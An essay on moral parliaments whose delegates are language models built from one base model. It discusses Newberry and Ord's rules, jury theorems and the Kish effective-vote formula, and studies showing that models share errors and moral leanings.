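# Correlated moral judgment among AI delegates built from one base model

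## How a moral parliament works and how language models are cast as its delegates

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory one finds at all plausible bargain and vote in an imagined assembly, and one acts on the result. Philosophers devised it to aid a single person's thinking, but since 2023 researchers have also designed versions in which language models are the delegates, each instructed to speak for one theory. Suppose a utilitarian delegate, who judges acts by the welfare they produce, agrees on a case with a deontologist, who judges them by duties and rules, and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. If they were three human philosophers from those schools, their agreement would be some reason to think the verdict safe whichever theory is true. But the three delegates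 are often one model run three times with different instructions. They may agree because the theories do or because the model leans that way in any role, and the vote would be the same either way.

### Moral uncertainty and the rules of the parliament

Moral uncertainty is doubt about basic moral questions, as opposed to doubt about facts. A person can be unsure what to have for dinner because they are unsure whether eating meat is wrong, just as they can be unsure what to wear because they don't know whether it will rain. A person's credence in a moral theory is the probability they assign to it. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) pose the problem of determining which options are appropriate for a person, given their credences and the options available.

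The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. His short public summary of 2009 left many details unspecified, and a later forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, called the model under-specified and invited readers to formalise it together. Newberry and Ord supplied the missing rules and tried them on a small case, Kira's Dinner.

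Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among a rule against ever eating pork and three kinds of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts. Two of these are Vertebrate Welfare, which counts pigs but treats clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare, which counts both.

| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
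|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Simpler rules would lead Kira to order different dishes. If she follows the theory in which she has the most credence, she orders the pie. But the result of that rule depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten variants, would have to act as an egoist, because each variant gets only 9%. If Kira picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance (30% plus 20%). This rule ignores how much is at stake. Under Human Welfare, the choice affects only a little pleasure at one meal,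 while under two other theories it involves the slaughter of creatures that count morally.

A rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, accounts for the stakes by scoring each option under each theory, weighting the scores by credence and adding them up. Newberry and Ord think it would probably favour the curry. But philosophers have no agreed scale for comparing a broken prohibition with a loss of welfare, and a theory with tiny credence can dominate the sum if its stakes are enormous. For example, even a small chance that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might determine everything one does.

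Each theory gets seats in the parliament in proportion to its credence, however urgent its delegates say the issues are. In a hundred-seat chamber for Kira, the four theories have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. The delegates first negotiate. They may trade votes across motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one ballot per motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots, so 40 votes out of 100 give a 40% chance. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. A bloc with 51 seats can ignore everyone else under an ordinary plurality rule, but here even a large majority has a reason to offer something to a bloc of ten, because ten votes add ten percentage points to an option's chance of winning.

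A lottery will sometimes pick an option that nearly everyone opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. They admit that real legislators would see through the trick, but in a thought experiment we can simply assume that the delegates don't know about it. This ignorance is harder to arrange with language models, because Newberry and Ord's report has been public for years and may well be in a model's training data.

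### Why the curry should win

Without negotiation, the pie in Kira's parliament gets 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 10, and the 20 No Pork delegates could vote for either the linguine or the curry. If they all choose the curry, the pie wins with a plurality even though 60 delegates oppose it. Under the lottery, the pie has a 40% chance however they vote. Most delegates therefore have a reason to bargain.

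The delegates of three theories strongly oppose the pie, and the ten Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly opposes the curry, though many delegates would prefer another dish. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the parliament to settle on the curry, but they acknowledge that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

The expectation rests entirely on strength of preference. If delegates voted head-to-head on rankings alone, the linguine would beat the curry by 70 votes to 10, with the No Pork delegates indifferent, and would beat the pie by 60 to 40. The curry gets through only if the Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare delegates recognise that this dinner matters little to their theories and give way, perhaps for a concession on another motion. A delegate therefore needs to know which losses its theory can accept, as well as which acts it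 permits. A panel whose members all favoured the least offensive option would also choose the curry, without any bargaining, and an observer who saw only the final vote could not tell the difference.

The parliamentary model has faults even with ideal delegates. With three theories of equal credence and three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A parliament that decides one issue at a time can also make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Voting once on everything one will ever do avoids this problem but gives hardly any practical guidance. Political theorists have also not agreed on an ideal parliament for Newberry and Ord to copy.

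People have nonetheless applied the idea. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* (Clatterbuck, 2025) presents software that represents worldviews as delegates. It is for donors who must choose, for instance, between medicine for people in immediate danger and air filtration against future disease.

### One network in several roles

To build a language model, developers first train a neural network on a very large amount of text, chiefly to predict what comes next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Moral concepts seem to form during pretraining without anyone teaching them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could identify moral categories in a model's internal activity, and other work in which the abstract principles that models stated did not match their concrete judgments.

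Developers then turn the base model into a usable assistant through post-training. They may reward answers that human raters prefer, or train the model to follow a set of written principles. Many of a model's refusals and leanings on contested questions come from this stage.

The last and by far the lightest of these is a role instruction, which is text placed before the case that assigns the model a theory to represent. It doesn't change the network, so the utilitarian and Kantian delegates have the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) and differ only in their instructions, which can be very short. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) gives its deontological assistant only its role and a statement that the rightness of an action depends on how well it follows norms. The model has to work out from its training which norms to follow and what to do when two of them conflict.

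*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes agents for care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics that join students in group discussion. In pilot sessions, short instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague answers, so the team wrote more detailed characters. The deontologist became Hoon Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science. The team began the main experiment once pilot participants reported that the agents represented their assigned perspectives consistently. That test is sensible for a classroom but weak for a moral parliament, because an agent can consistently sound like a Kantian and still reach verdicts that Kant's theory does not support.

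The alternative is to train a delegate for its role. *MoralReason* (2025) adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning to 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and rewards a model for decisions and for reasoning that fit the assigned theory. Delegates trained this way could differ in their weights as well as their instructions, though they would still come from one base model.

### The Automated Parliament of 2023

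The moral parliament entered AI safety in 2023 as a proposal for steering a powerful AI agent. The agent would simulate delegates in proportion to people's credences in moral theories, say 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantianism and virtue ethics, and then act on the parliament's decision. The main appeal was that delegates could compromise. For example, utilitarians might want to replace humanity with digital minds capable of more wellbeing, which Kantians would never accept, but both could agree to let humans stay and live as well as possible. This would make the agent less likely to take a single theory to its extreme, though it would not guarantee safety. The proposal also did not specify how to build the delegates.

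*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a design in which each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that suits the delegate's moral theory. A modifier edits other delegates' answers, with the aim of bringing them closer to that theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. An evaluator scores how well an answer fits the theory, from 0 to 1. The answers pass from delegate to delegate in a circle until each modifier has edited every answer except its own delegate's.

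Their illustration has twenty people on a desert island with little food. The virtue ethicist wants to feed those in need. The deontologist edits this to add that everyone has a right to food, and the utilitarian then has the group hold back what remains as a reward for productive work. When the circle closes, all the evaluators score all the finished answers, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. For three theories with credences w₁, w₂ and w₃, the total for an answer A is

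S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + w₃s₃(A),

where s₁(A) is the score from the first theory's evaluator, and so on.

Training would give the modifiers their incentive to compromise. Each modifier would earn rewards for its own evaluator's score, for the total score across all theories, and for producing the leading answer of a round. It would earn the last reward only if its own evaluator scored the answer above a minimum, so that a "people pleaser" that ignored its theory could not earn it.

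Ouwerx and colleagues intended the delegates to believe that proportional chances voting would be used, but their procedure includes no vote. Newberry and Ord had already remarked that adding up weighted scores, with no bargaining or strategic voting, is just expected choiceworthiness presented as a parliament. Anything distinctively parliamentary in the Automated Parliament must therefore happen during the editing, and the final sum does not protect against a bias that all the evaluators share.

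Ouwerx and colleagues ran short of time and tested only the evaluators, not the editing. They gave three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 example questions with answers, each with human-picked scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The chatbots then scored 20 further items, and the team compared their scores with human-picked ones. The loss, given here without the minus sign the team put before it, is the sum of the squared differences over all 60 scores. The baseline was the same three chatbots without the examples.

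| Chatbot | Loss without examples | Loss with examples | Reduction | Typical gap per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% | 0.45 → 0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% | 0.42 → 0.25 |

The paper's headline figure, a 57.3% reduction in loss, is the average of the three percentages. The last column, calculated from the losses, is the square root of the average squared gap. Even after the examples, a score was typically off by more than a fifth of the scale.

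The improvement is hard to attribute to the parliament. Ouwerx and colleagues say the baseline chatbots gave one value for all three theories, but their appendix lists three separate values for nearly every item a chatbot scored, and these usually differ. If the appendix is right, the 40 examples were the main difference between the two conditions, and the test shows that a chatbot comes closer to people's scores after seeing some of those scores.

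Ten of the 20 test answers begin with "No", such as one advising against lying on a résumé. At baseline, Bard gave each of these a deontology score of 0.3 or less, while the human scores ranged from 0.5 to 1. Bard seems to have been rating the lie rather than the advice against it. These ten items account for over four fifths of its baseline loss, so a good part of its improvement, which was the largest, may come from learning what it was supposed to score.

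The test also provides no evidence about whether the delegates are independent, because each chatbot produced the scores for all three theories and nobody compared its errors across theories. The Automated Parliament is best read as an early blueprint with a small trial of one component.

### Panels built since 2025

Later systems use newer models, and each keeps a different part of the parliament. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, keep the credences but leave out discussion between delegates. Their prompt describes five families of moral theory (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics) and tells one language model to put credence 1.0 in one of them and 0 in the rest. The model reasons through a situation, such as an agent looking for milk in a room full of crying babies,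 and gives each available action a probability. Dubey and colleagues merge the answers for the different theories into one set of probabilities and use it as a reward for a separate agent that learns by trial and error.

The delegates in this system never communicate, so none can persuade the others. But the step that merges their answers draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence whose standard rule assumes that the sources are independent. That assumption is doubtful when all five answers come from one model.

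Other work focuses on one component of a moral parliament. *Accounting for Context* (2026) derives credences from the share of people who endorse each theory and examines how the context of a decision shifts those credences. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) assigns a theory to the judge of a debate and lets the operator change it.

ADEPT, a bioethics system that Zohny (2025) built in *Simulating Ethics*, is the closest thing to a sitting parliament. All six members of a panel are OpenAI's model o3. Each member's instruction file is much fuller than a sentence or two and lists a core principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and moves that the character must avoid. The members make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot. Each has one seat, with no credences, and they choose from a fixed set of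 options, so they cannot draft a compromise as Kira's delegates could. Some members represent a profession or a group of people instead of a moral theory.

Zohny gave the panel a scenario with 58 patients and 32 ventilators, and four rules for allocating the ventilators. He ran the debate twice. A disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist took part both times. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist joined them in the first debate, and a deontologist and a legal arbiter replaced those two in the second.

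Both panels voted four to two to rank patients by prognosis and break ties with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and front-line health staff, but the coalitions were quite different. Of the four members who sat twice, three changed their votes (four according to the paper's abstract, but its vote tables show the disability-rights advocate backing the same rule both times). The nurse and the consequentialist joined the majority in the second debate, and the virtue ethicist left it. In the first debate, the consequentialist had argued that taking ventilators from patients who were getting worse would save six to nine more lives. In the second, it counted the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma, and supported the lottery. Zohny calls this reasoning "adaptively convenient".

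The same rule, a tie-break lottery, won both debates, although Zohny presents them as evidence that a panel's membership can change the outcome. Membership did change how the delegates voted and why. Zohny suggests that o3 may favour options that seem fair or uncontroversial without being told to, which would produce the same winner even as coalitions shifted. The lottery may equally be a real compromise. Two debates can't settle this, and with only one run per panel, some of the changed votes may be due to chance. A simple first test would have been to give o3 the same case many times with no character to play.

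## What independence means when delegates represent different moral theories

Running o3 on the ventilator case without a character would show which rule it favours by default, but not whether Zohny's six panel members were wrong to agree on a lottery. If their job was to work out the best rule, six versions of one opinion provide little more evidence than one. If their job was to represent different theories and groups, their agreement is fine as long as each of those theories and groups would actually accept the lottery.

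Jurors try to determine whether the defendant committed the crime, and a court asks twelve people because twelve estimates should be more reliable than one. Parliamentary delegates speak for someone or something else. Newberry and Ord have them represent the interests of each moral theory, so a delegate for a false theory does its job well when it argues for that theory's false verdicts. A good delegate therefore needs high fidelity rather than the accuracy expected of a juror, meaning that it usually gives the verdict its theory in fact supports.

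Delegates who share a moral theory should agree. Before any bargaining, all 40 Human Welfare delegates in Kira's parliament should back the pork pie. Their number reflects Kira's credence in the theory, so they don't need to have judged the question independently. Newberry and Ord even count it as an advantage that splitting a theory into ten varieties would not change the vote, as long as the varieties agree on the choice at hand. On a jury, by contrast, 40 people who were certain to think alike would provide no more evidence than one.

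Delegates for different theories may also be right to agree. Three of Kira's theories forbid the pie, and their 60 delegates should all say so. But Human Welfare and No Pork give opposite verdicts on all three dishes. If a delegate from each gave the same verdict on a dish, one of the two would be misrepresenting its theory.

### Excess agreement

Agreement between delegates therefore matters for a parliament only when their theories don't justify it. Excess agreement is the rate at which two delegates agree minus the rate at which their theories agree on the same cases. Suppose a Kantian and a utilitarian delegate answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a doctor may lie to a frightened patient. Philosophers who know both theories conclude that the theories agree on 60 of them. The delegates agree on 85, so their excess agreement is 25 percentage points.

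At most 60 of the 85 agreements can fall where the theories agree, which leaves at least 25 where the theories disagree. In each of those 25 cases one theory requires yes and the other no, yet both delegates gave the same answer. Exactly one of them has therefore left its theory. The simplest pattern that fits the numbers is this:

| | Delegates agree | Delegates disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
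| Theories agree | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Theories disagree | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The 25 unlicensed agreements are a minimum. If the delegates also wrongly disagreed on ten of the cases where their theories agree, they would need 35 unlicensed agreements to reach 85. For yes/no verdicts, excess agreement equals the rate of unlicensed agreement minus the rate of unlicensed disagreement, so a score of zero can result from equal amounts of both. The measure also misses cases in which both theories say yes and both delegates say no. It cannot exceed the rate at which the theories disagree, here 40 points, so a set of cases on which the theories rarely disagree will give a low score however poor the delegates are. With three or more options, both delegates may depart from their theories and choose the same third option, so agreement between delegates whose theories disagree shows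 only that at least one of them has strayed.

The comparison has to use each delegate's initial statement of what its theory supports, made before any bargaining. Those statements should match the theories, but the final votes need not. Kira's delegates may all vote for the curry because they struck a deal, which is what the parliament is for. The measure also works only for theories with definite verdicts. It is of little use for a panel member who represents intensive-care nurses, because nobody has established what a nurse, as a nurse, must conclude about ventilators.

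A researcher might instead record each delegate's errors, judged by its own theory, and check whether the two delegates err on the same cases. In the example, this would be badly misleading. Suppose the Kantian delegate makes 20 of the 25 departures and the utilitarian makes five, as could happen if the base model leans utilitarian. They never err on the same case, whereas two delegates with these error rates and independent errors would both err on about one case in 100 (20% of 5%). The correlation between their errors is therefore slightly negative, at about −0.11. By that measure, the pair looks slightly more independent than two unrelated delegates, although they give the same answer on 25 of the 40 questions that divide their theories.

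### Condorcet's theorem and a shared cause

Correlated errors are the right thing to look for when all the voters are trying to find the same answer. The classic result for this case is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, state it for a yes/no question. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right answer, and the votes are independent given the right answer, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

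The phrase "once the right answer is fixed" is needed because accurate voters often agree simply by being right. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) describes two students who each answer correctly five times in six. They must reach the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Their opinions are independent in the relevant sense if, given that a particular answer is true, learning that one student reached it doesn't change the chance that the other did.

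If nine voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But suppose the voters share a blind spot, so that all nine are wrong on 20% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), so testing them one at a time would not reveal a difference, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time.

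| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One voter is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of 9 is right | 90% | 80% |
| Majority of 101 is right | over 99.9% | 80% |
| A unanimous vote of 9 is right | 99.95% | 55% |

Adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because all of them are wrong whenever the question falls in the blind spot. The last row assumes that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Nine independent voters hardly ever agree on a wrong answer, so a unanimous answer from them is almost certainly right. The dependent voters are unanimous in about 44% of cases, and in nearly half of those they are all wrong because the question falls in the blind spot. An eight-to-one vote among the dependent voters would be much stronger evidence for the majority's answer than a unanimous one, since a single dissenter shows that the question is outside the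 blind spot.

This is an extreme case, because a real shared bias would seldom affect every voter, but it shows that unanimity can be a worse sign than a lopsided split.

A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, expresses such dependence as an effective number of votes. For k voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation r,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

n_eff is the size of the independent panel whose share of wrong votes would vary from case to case as much as the correlated panel's does. In the example, two given voters both err with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 0.21, compared with 0.09 if they were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of one voter's error (0.7 × 0.3) gives a correlation r of about 0.58. The nine voters are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. As the number of voters k grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so even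 a million such voters would be equivalent to only about 1.7.

The effective number of votes does not translate directly into accuracy. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. The nine dependent voters nominally count as only 1.6 independent votes, but their majority is correct slightly more often than that. The formula also works best when all pairs of voters have roughly the same correlation, because r is an average over pairs.

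Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models and found them equivalent to about two independent votes, but those models were all looking for one correct label, as jurors do. When delegates represent different theories, the formula can be badly wrong. It would count the two delegates above, one Kantian and one utilitarian, as about 2.3 independent voters because their errors have a correlation of −0.11.

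### A jury that hears the same evidence

Dietrich and List prove that a ceiling like the 80% one in the example exists whenever voters rely on shared evidence that might mislead them. In one of their illustrations, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. All the jurors hear about the hair, and adding jurors adds no new evidence. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the ten votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

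Dietrich and List therefore assume that the truth affects each juror's vote only through the evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another, and knowing the truth as well would not help to predict them.

They also change what it means for a juror to be competent. More than half of the time, a competent juror reads any given body of evidence as an ideal observer would, meaning someone who doesn't know the truth but makes the best possible use of the evidence. In a large enough jury, the majority almost certainly agrees with the ideal observer, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Voting can cancel out the jurors' separate misreadings, but it can't correct misleading evidence.

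Earlier models covered other kinds of dependence, such as jurors who follow an opinion leader. In those models, adding jurors usually still brings the probability of a correct majority verdict toward certainty, though more slowly, as long as the correlations are not too high. When jurors share evidence, that probability approaches a limit below certainty.

A large unanimous vote therefore has limited value. If q is the prior probability of guilt, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the evidence points the right way when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent, then the probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty vote approaches

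1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q) × ((1 − p₀)/p₁))

as the jury grows. With q at one half and evidence that is reliable 90% of the time either way, the result is 90%. A court that required 95% could never convict on the vote alone. Dietrich and List remark that when the limit falls below the court's threshold, even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough.

Dietrich and List's model probably overestimates the reliability of a panel of delegates from one base model. They assume that jurors misread evidence independently of one another. The delegates share the description of the case, which corresponds to the evidence, but they also share what the base model learned in pretraining about how to interpret it. If the delegates share a misreading, a larger panel will settle on the base model's habitual interpretation, which may not be the ideal one.

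The model is also about factual questions. Applying it to a moral verdict assumes that there is a right answer and that the voters are trying to find it. An AI model asked for its own view on a moral case might fit this description, but a delegate with an assigned theory doesn't. When two theories give opposite answers to a yes/no question, one of the delegates faithfully representing them must be wrong.

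### Whether dependent agreement adds evidence

Philosophers have argued about how strong the evidence from agreement is when people's judgments depend on one another. Barnett begins with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three equally good classmates. Anna has answered not-p, and Beth and Chad have answered p. The two-to-one majority favours p, unless Chad copied from Beth, in which case his answer seems to add nothing.

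Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly both think independence matters when counting opinions, though they differ on how far one should give way to people who disagree. Elga's *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007) defends views that recommend moving towards a trusted adviser on many matters, but not on disagreement itself. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) gives more weight to the original evidence, so someone who read it correctly need not give a colleague's opposite reading equal weight. But Kelly also describes a mathematician with a sound proof whose colleagues each say it is faulty when she asks them one by one. She should become less confident, and as more opinions come in, they eventually outweigh the original evidence. Kelly specifies that the colleagues did not influence one another. Barnett quotes him elsewhere as saying that "numbers mean little in the absence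 of independence", and quotes Elga as calling a similar principle "completely uncontroversial".

Jennifer Lackey disputed the principle in 2013. As Barnett explains her argument, the evidence that one person's agreement adds depends on how that person relied on the other. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, his agreement adds something, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he checked only that Beth is good at logic, his agreement still adds some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to the irrational way he formed his belief. She reasons that Chad is then no longer Beth's intellectual equal, so the case doesn't test a principle about equals.

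Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They all look at the same chicken and judge it to be male. An onlooker should be 90% confident that it is male, just as if only one of them had looked. This holds even if they learned the method separately and have never met, because their agreement was certain in advance.

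Barnett turns this into a general test. An opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion one already had. The test also explains what is right in Lackey's examples. Chad's agreement with Beth adds something if he had a 50% chance of catching a mistake of hers, because his agreement was not certain in advance, but it adds nothing if he always accepts her answer after "checking" it. Likewise, if Beth persuades Chad with an argument, his agreement adds to her opinion only to the extent that he might have rejected what she said, and it adds little if he would have accepted a bad argument just as readily.

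I find no sign in these cases that contact between the voters is necessary for dependence, and this matters for language models.

Two delegates built from one base model can fail Barnett's test for independence even if they never communicate. His closest parallel is two students who never copy from each other but have the same teacher, who explains some topics well and others badly. They tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent students. If two independent students are each right five times in six, agreement raises the probability that their answer is correct from 83% to 96%. If the students have the same teacher, agreement raises it to somewhere between those figures.

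Repeated runs of one delegate can give different verdicts because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Barnett describes a similar case in which Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad's answers are not fully predictable and are right more often than wrong, but they are useless to anyone who has already seen Beth's. Similarly, a few more runs help establish what the model tends to say about a case, but once that is clear, further runs provide no more evidence about whether it is right.

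Role instructions could in principle make agreement more valuable. Barnett also describes two reliable students who look for chances to disagree with each other and so never make the same mistake. When they do agree, they are certain to be right. Kantian and utilitarian instructions are meant to make two delegates diverge, and agreement between the delegates is impressive for the same reason only if the instructions succeed. If an observer could have predicted both answers from the model's default verdict, the agreement adds little evidence.

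### Is fair representation enough?

A defender of the moral parliament could accept all of this and reply that a parliament does not need independent evidence, because its weights come from the decision-maker's credences. If every theory that Kira finds plausible forbids a dish, the dish is forbidden whichever of them is true, regardless of how the delegates reached their views. On this view, one careful clerk who understood all four theories could cast all 100 votes, and building every delegate from the same model is no worse than that.

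The reply is correct as long as the clerk makes no mistakes. Suppose the base model wrongly treats clams as unable to feel anything, when in Kira's case the linguine really does harm them. All the delegates share the error, but it changes only the Animal Welfare delegates' verdict. They now see no objection to the linguine and prefer it to the curry, since Kira would enjoy it more. The other delegates already preferred the linguine or were indifferent, so nobody is left to argue for the curry. The linguine looks like an easy compromise because the only delegates whose theory seriously objects to it don't raise the objection.

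A single mistaken delegate from a different model could do similar harm to its theory, but sharing a base model removes two safeguards. Delegates from other models might point out the mistake during discussion, and if the theory has several seats, its other delegates might outvote the mistaken one. What a theory implies about a case is often a question with one right answer, so its delegates should agree, but their agreement is more reliable if they could have disagreed. If nine delegates each misread their theory 30% of the time, independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. If they always misread it together, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single delegate.

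A pull towards the default verdict causes a different problem, because it moves votes from one theory to another. On each of the 40 yes/no questions where the Kantian and utilitarian theories disagree, the default verdict must match one theory's answer. Suppose it matches the utilitarian answer on 32 questions and the Kantian answer on eight, and that delegates whose theory disagrees with it adopt it five times in eight. The Kantians then abandon their theory on 20 questions and the utilitarians on five, which produces the 25 points of excess agreement.

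If each theory has 50 of the 100 seats and all the delegates of a theory behave alike, the Kantian answer gets all 100 votes on five of the 40 disputed questions, 50 votes on 15 and none on 20. The Kantian theory has 50% of the credence, but its answer gets an average of 31% of the votes. Adding Kantian delegates would not win it any votes on the last 20 questions, because the new delegates would also vote for the other theory's answer.

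The chamber is unanimous on 85 of the 100 questions, but on 25 of those (29%), its answer conflicts with one of the two theories and no delegate has said so. A person who reads the result has no easy way to notice these conflicts.

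## Errors and moral leanings that models share before any discussion

The mistake about clams and the default verdict that drew the Kantian delegates away from their theory were both invented examples. Researchers can test whether real models share such errors and leanings by having each model answer alone, before anyone assigns roles or starts a debate. Most of these comparisons involve models from different developers, and the most precise ones use exam questions and language exercises. How much we can learn from them about a parliament of identical models depends partly on why the compared models resemble one another.

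### Wrong answers in common

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 general-knowledge questions with three wrong options each. On average, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42% and the chance rate was 13%.

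Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. In the larger collection, with accuracy and other features held constant, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture (the general design of the network) agreed 7.6 points more often. In the smaller collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while a shared company added only 2.2 points.

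Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the accuracy effect, since strong models would then agree on answers that the key wrongly counts as errors. If the effect is real, using better models would improve a parliament less than hoped, because they would make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

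Kohli measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of having several models vote. In the main test, models judged whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes under Kish's formula.

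The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, accounting for differences in item difficulty, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The judges also shared a tendency to see contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of their mistakes on the 51 items.

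Other tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Effective votes, 9 models | Effective votes, 10 people | Majority correct | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better of two explanations | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | n/a | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

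The human figures call for caution because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of human answers and treated the annotators as interchangeable. By Kish's formula, 5.79 effective votes out of ten imply a correlation of about 0.08, so nine people would be worth about 5.5 votes on the main set. The scoring also favored people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them gave. A misconception shared by nearly everyone would have been scored as correct, while a misreading shared only by the models counted as an error. Even so, the models' dependence is too large to attribute to ambiguous items. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes.

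More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, and also tried a standard method that infers each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges erred independently. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot answers but did worse than a plain majority on the choice of explanations. When all nine judges make the same mistake, no formula can recover the right answer from their votes.

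Delegates in a parliament usually reason at length before they vote. When Kohli asked the judges to write out their reasoning, the average correlation rose to 0.456 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Kohli did not test persona prompts, which most resemble a delegate's instructions.

These results are directly relevant to the facts that delegates rely on, such as whether clams feel pain or how many patients a triage rule would save. They are less relevant to how delegates reach a verdict from those facts, because two delegates with different moral theories should often reach different verdicts.

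### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Many moral choices depend on predictions, and language models also seem to share errors in their predictions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models.

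The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so some of the answers might have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, practically unchanged from 0.77. This filter is imperfect because it removes questions that the models all got right, whether through leakage or skill, and keeps those they all got wrong.

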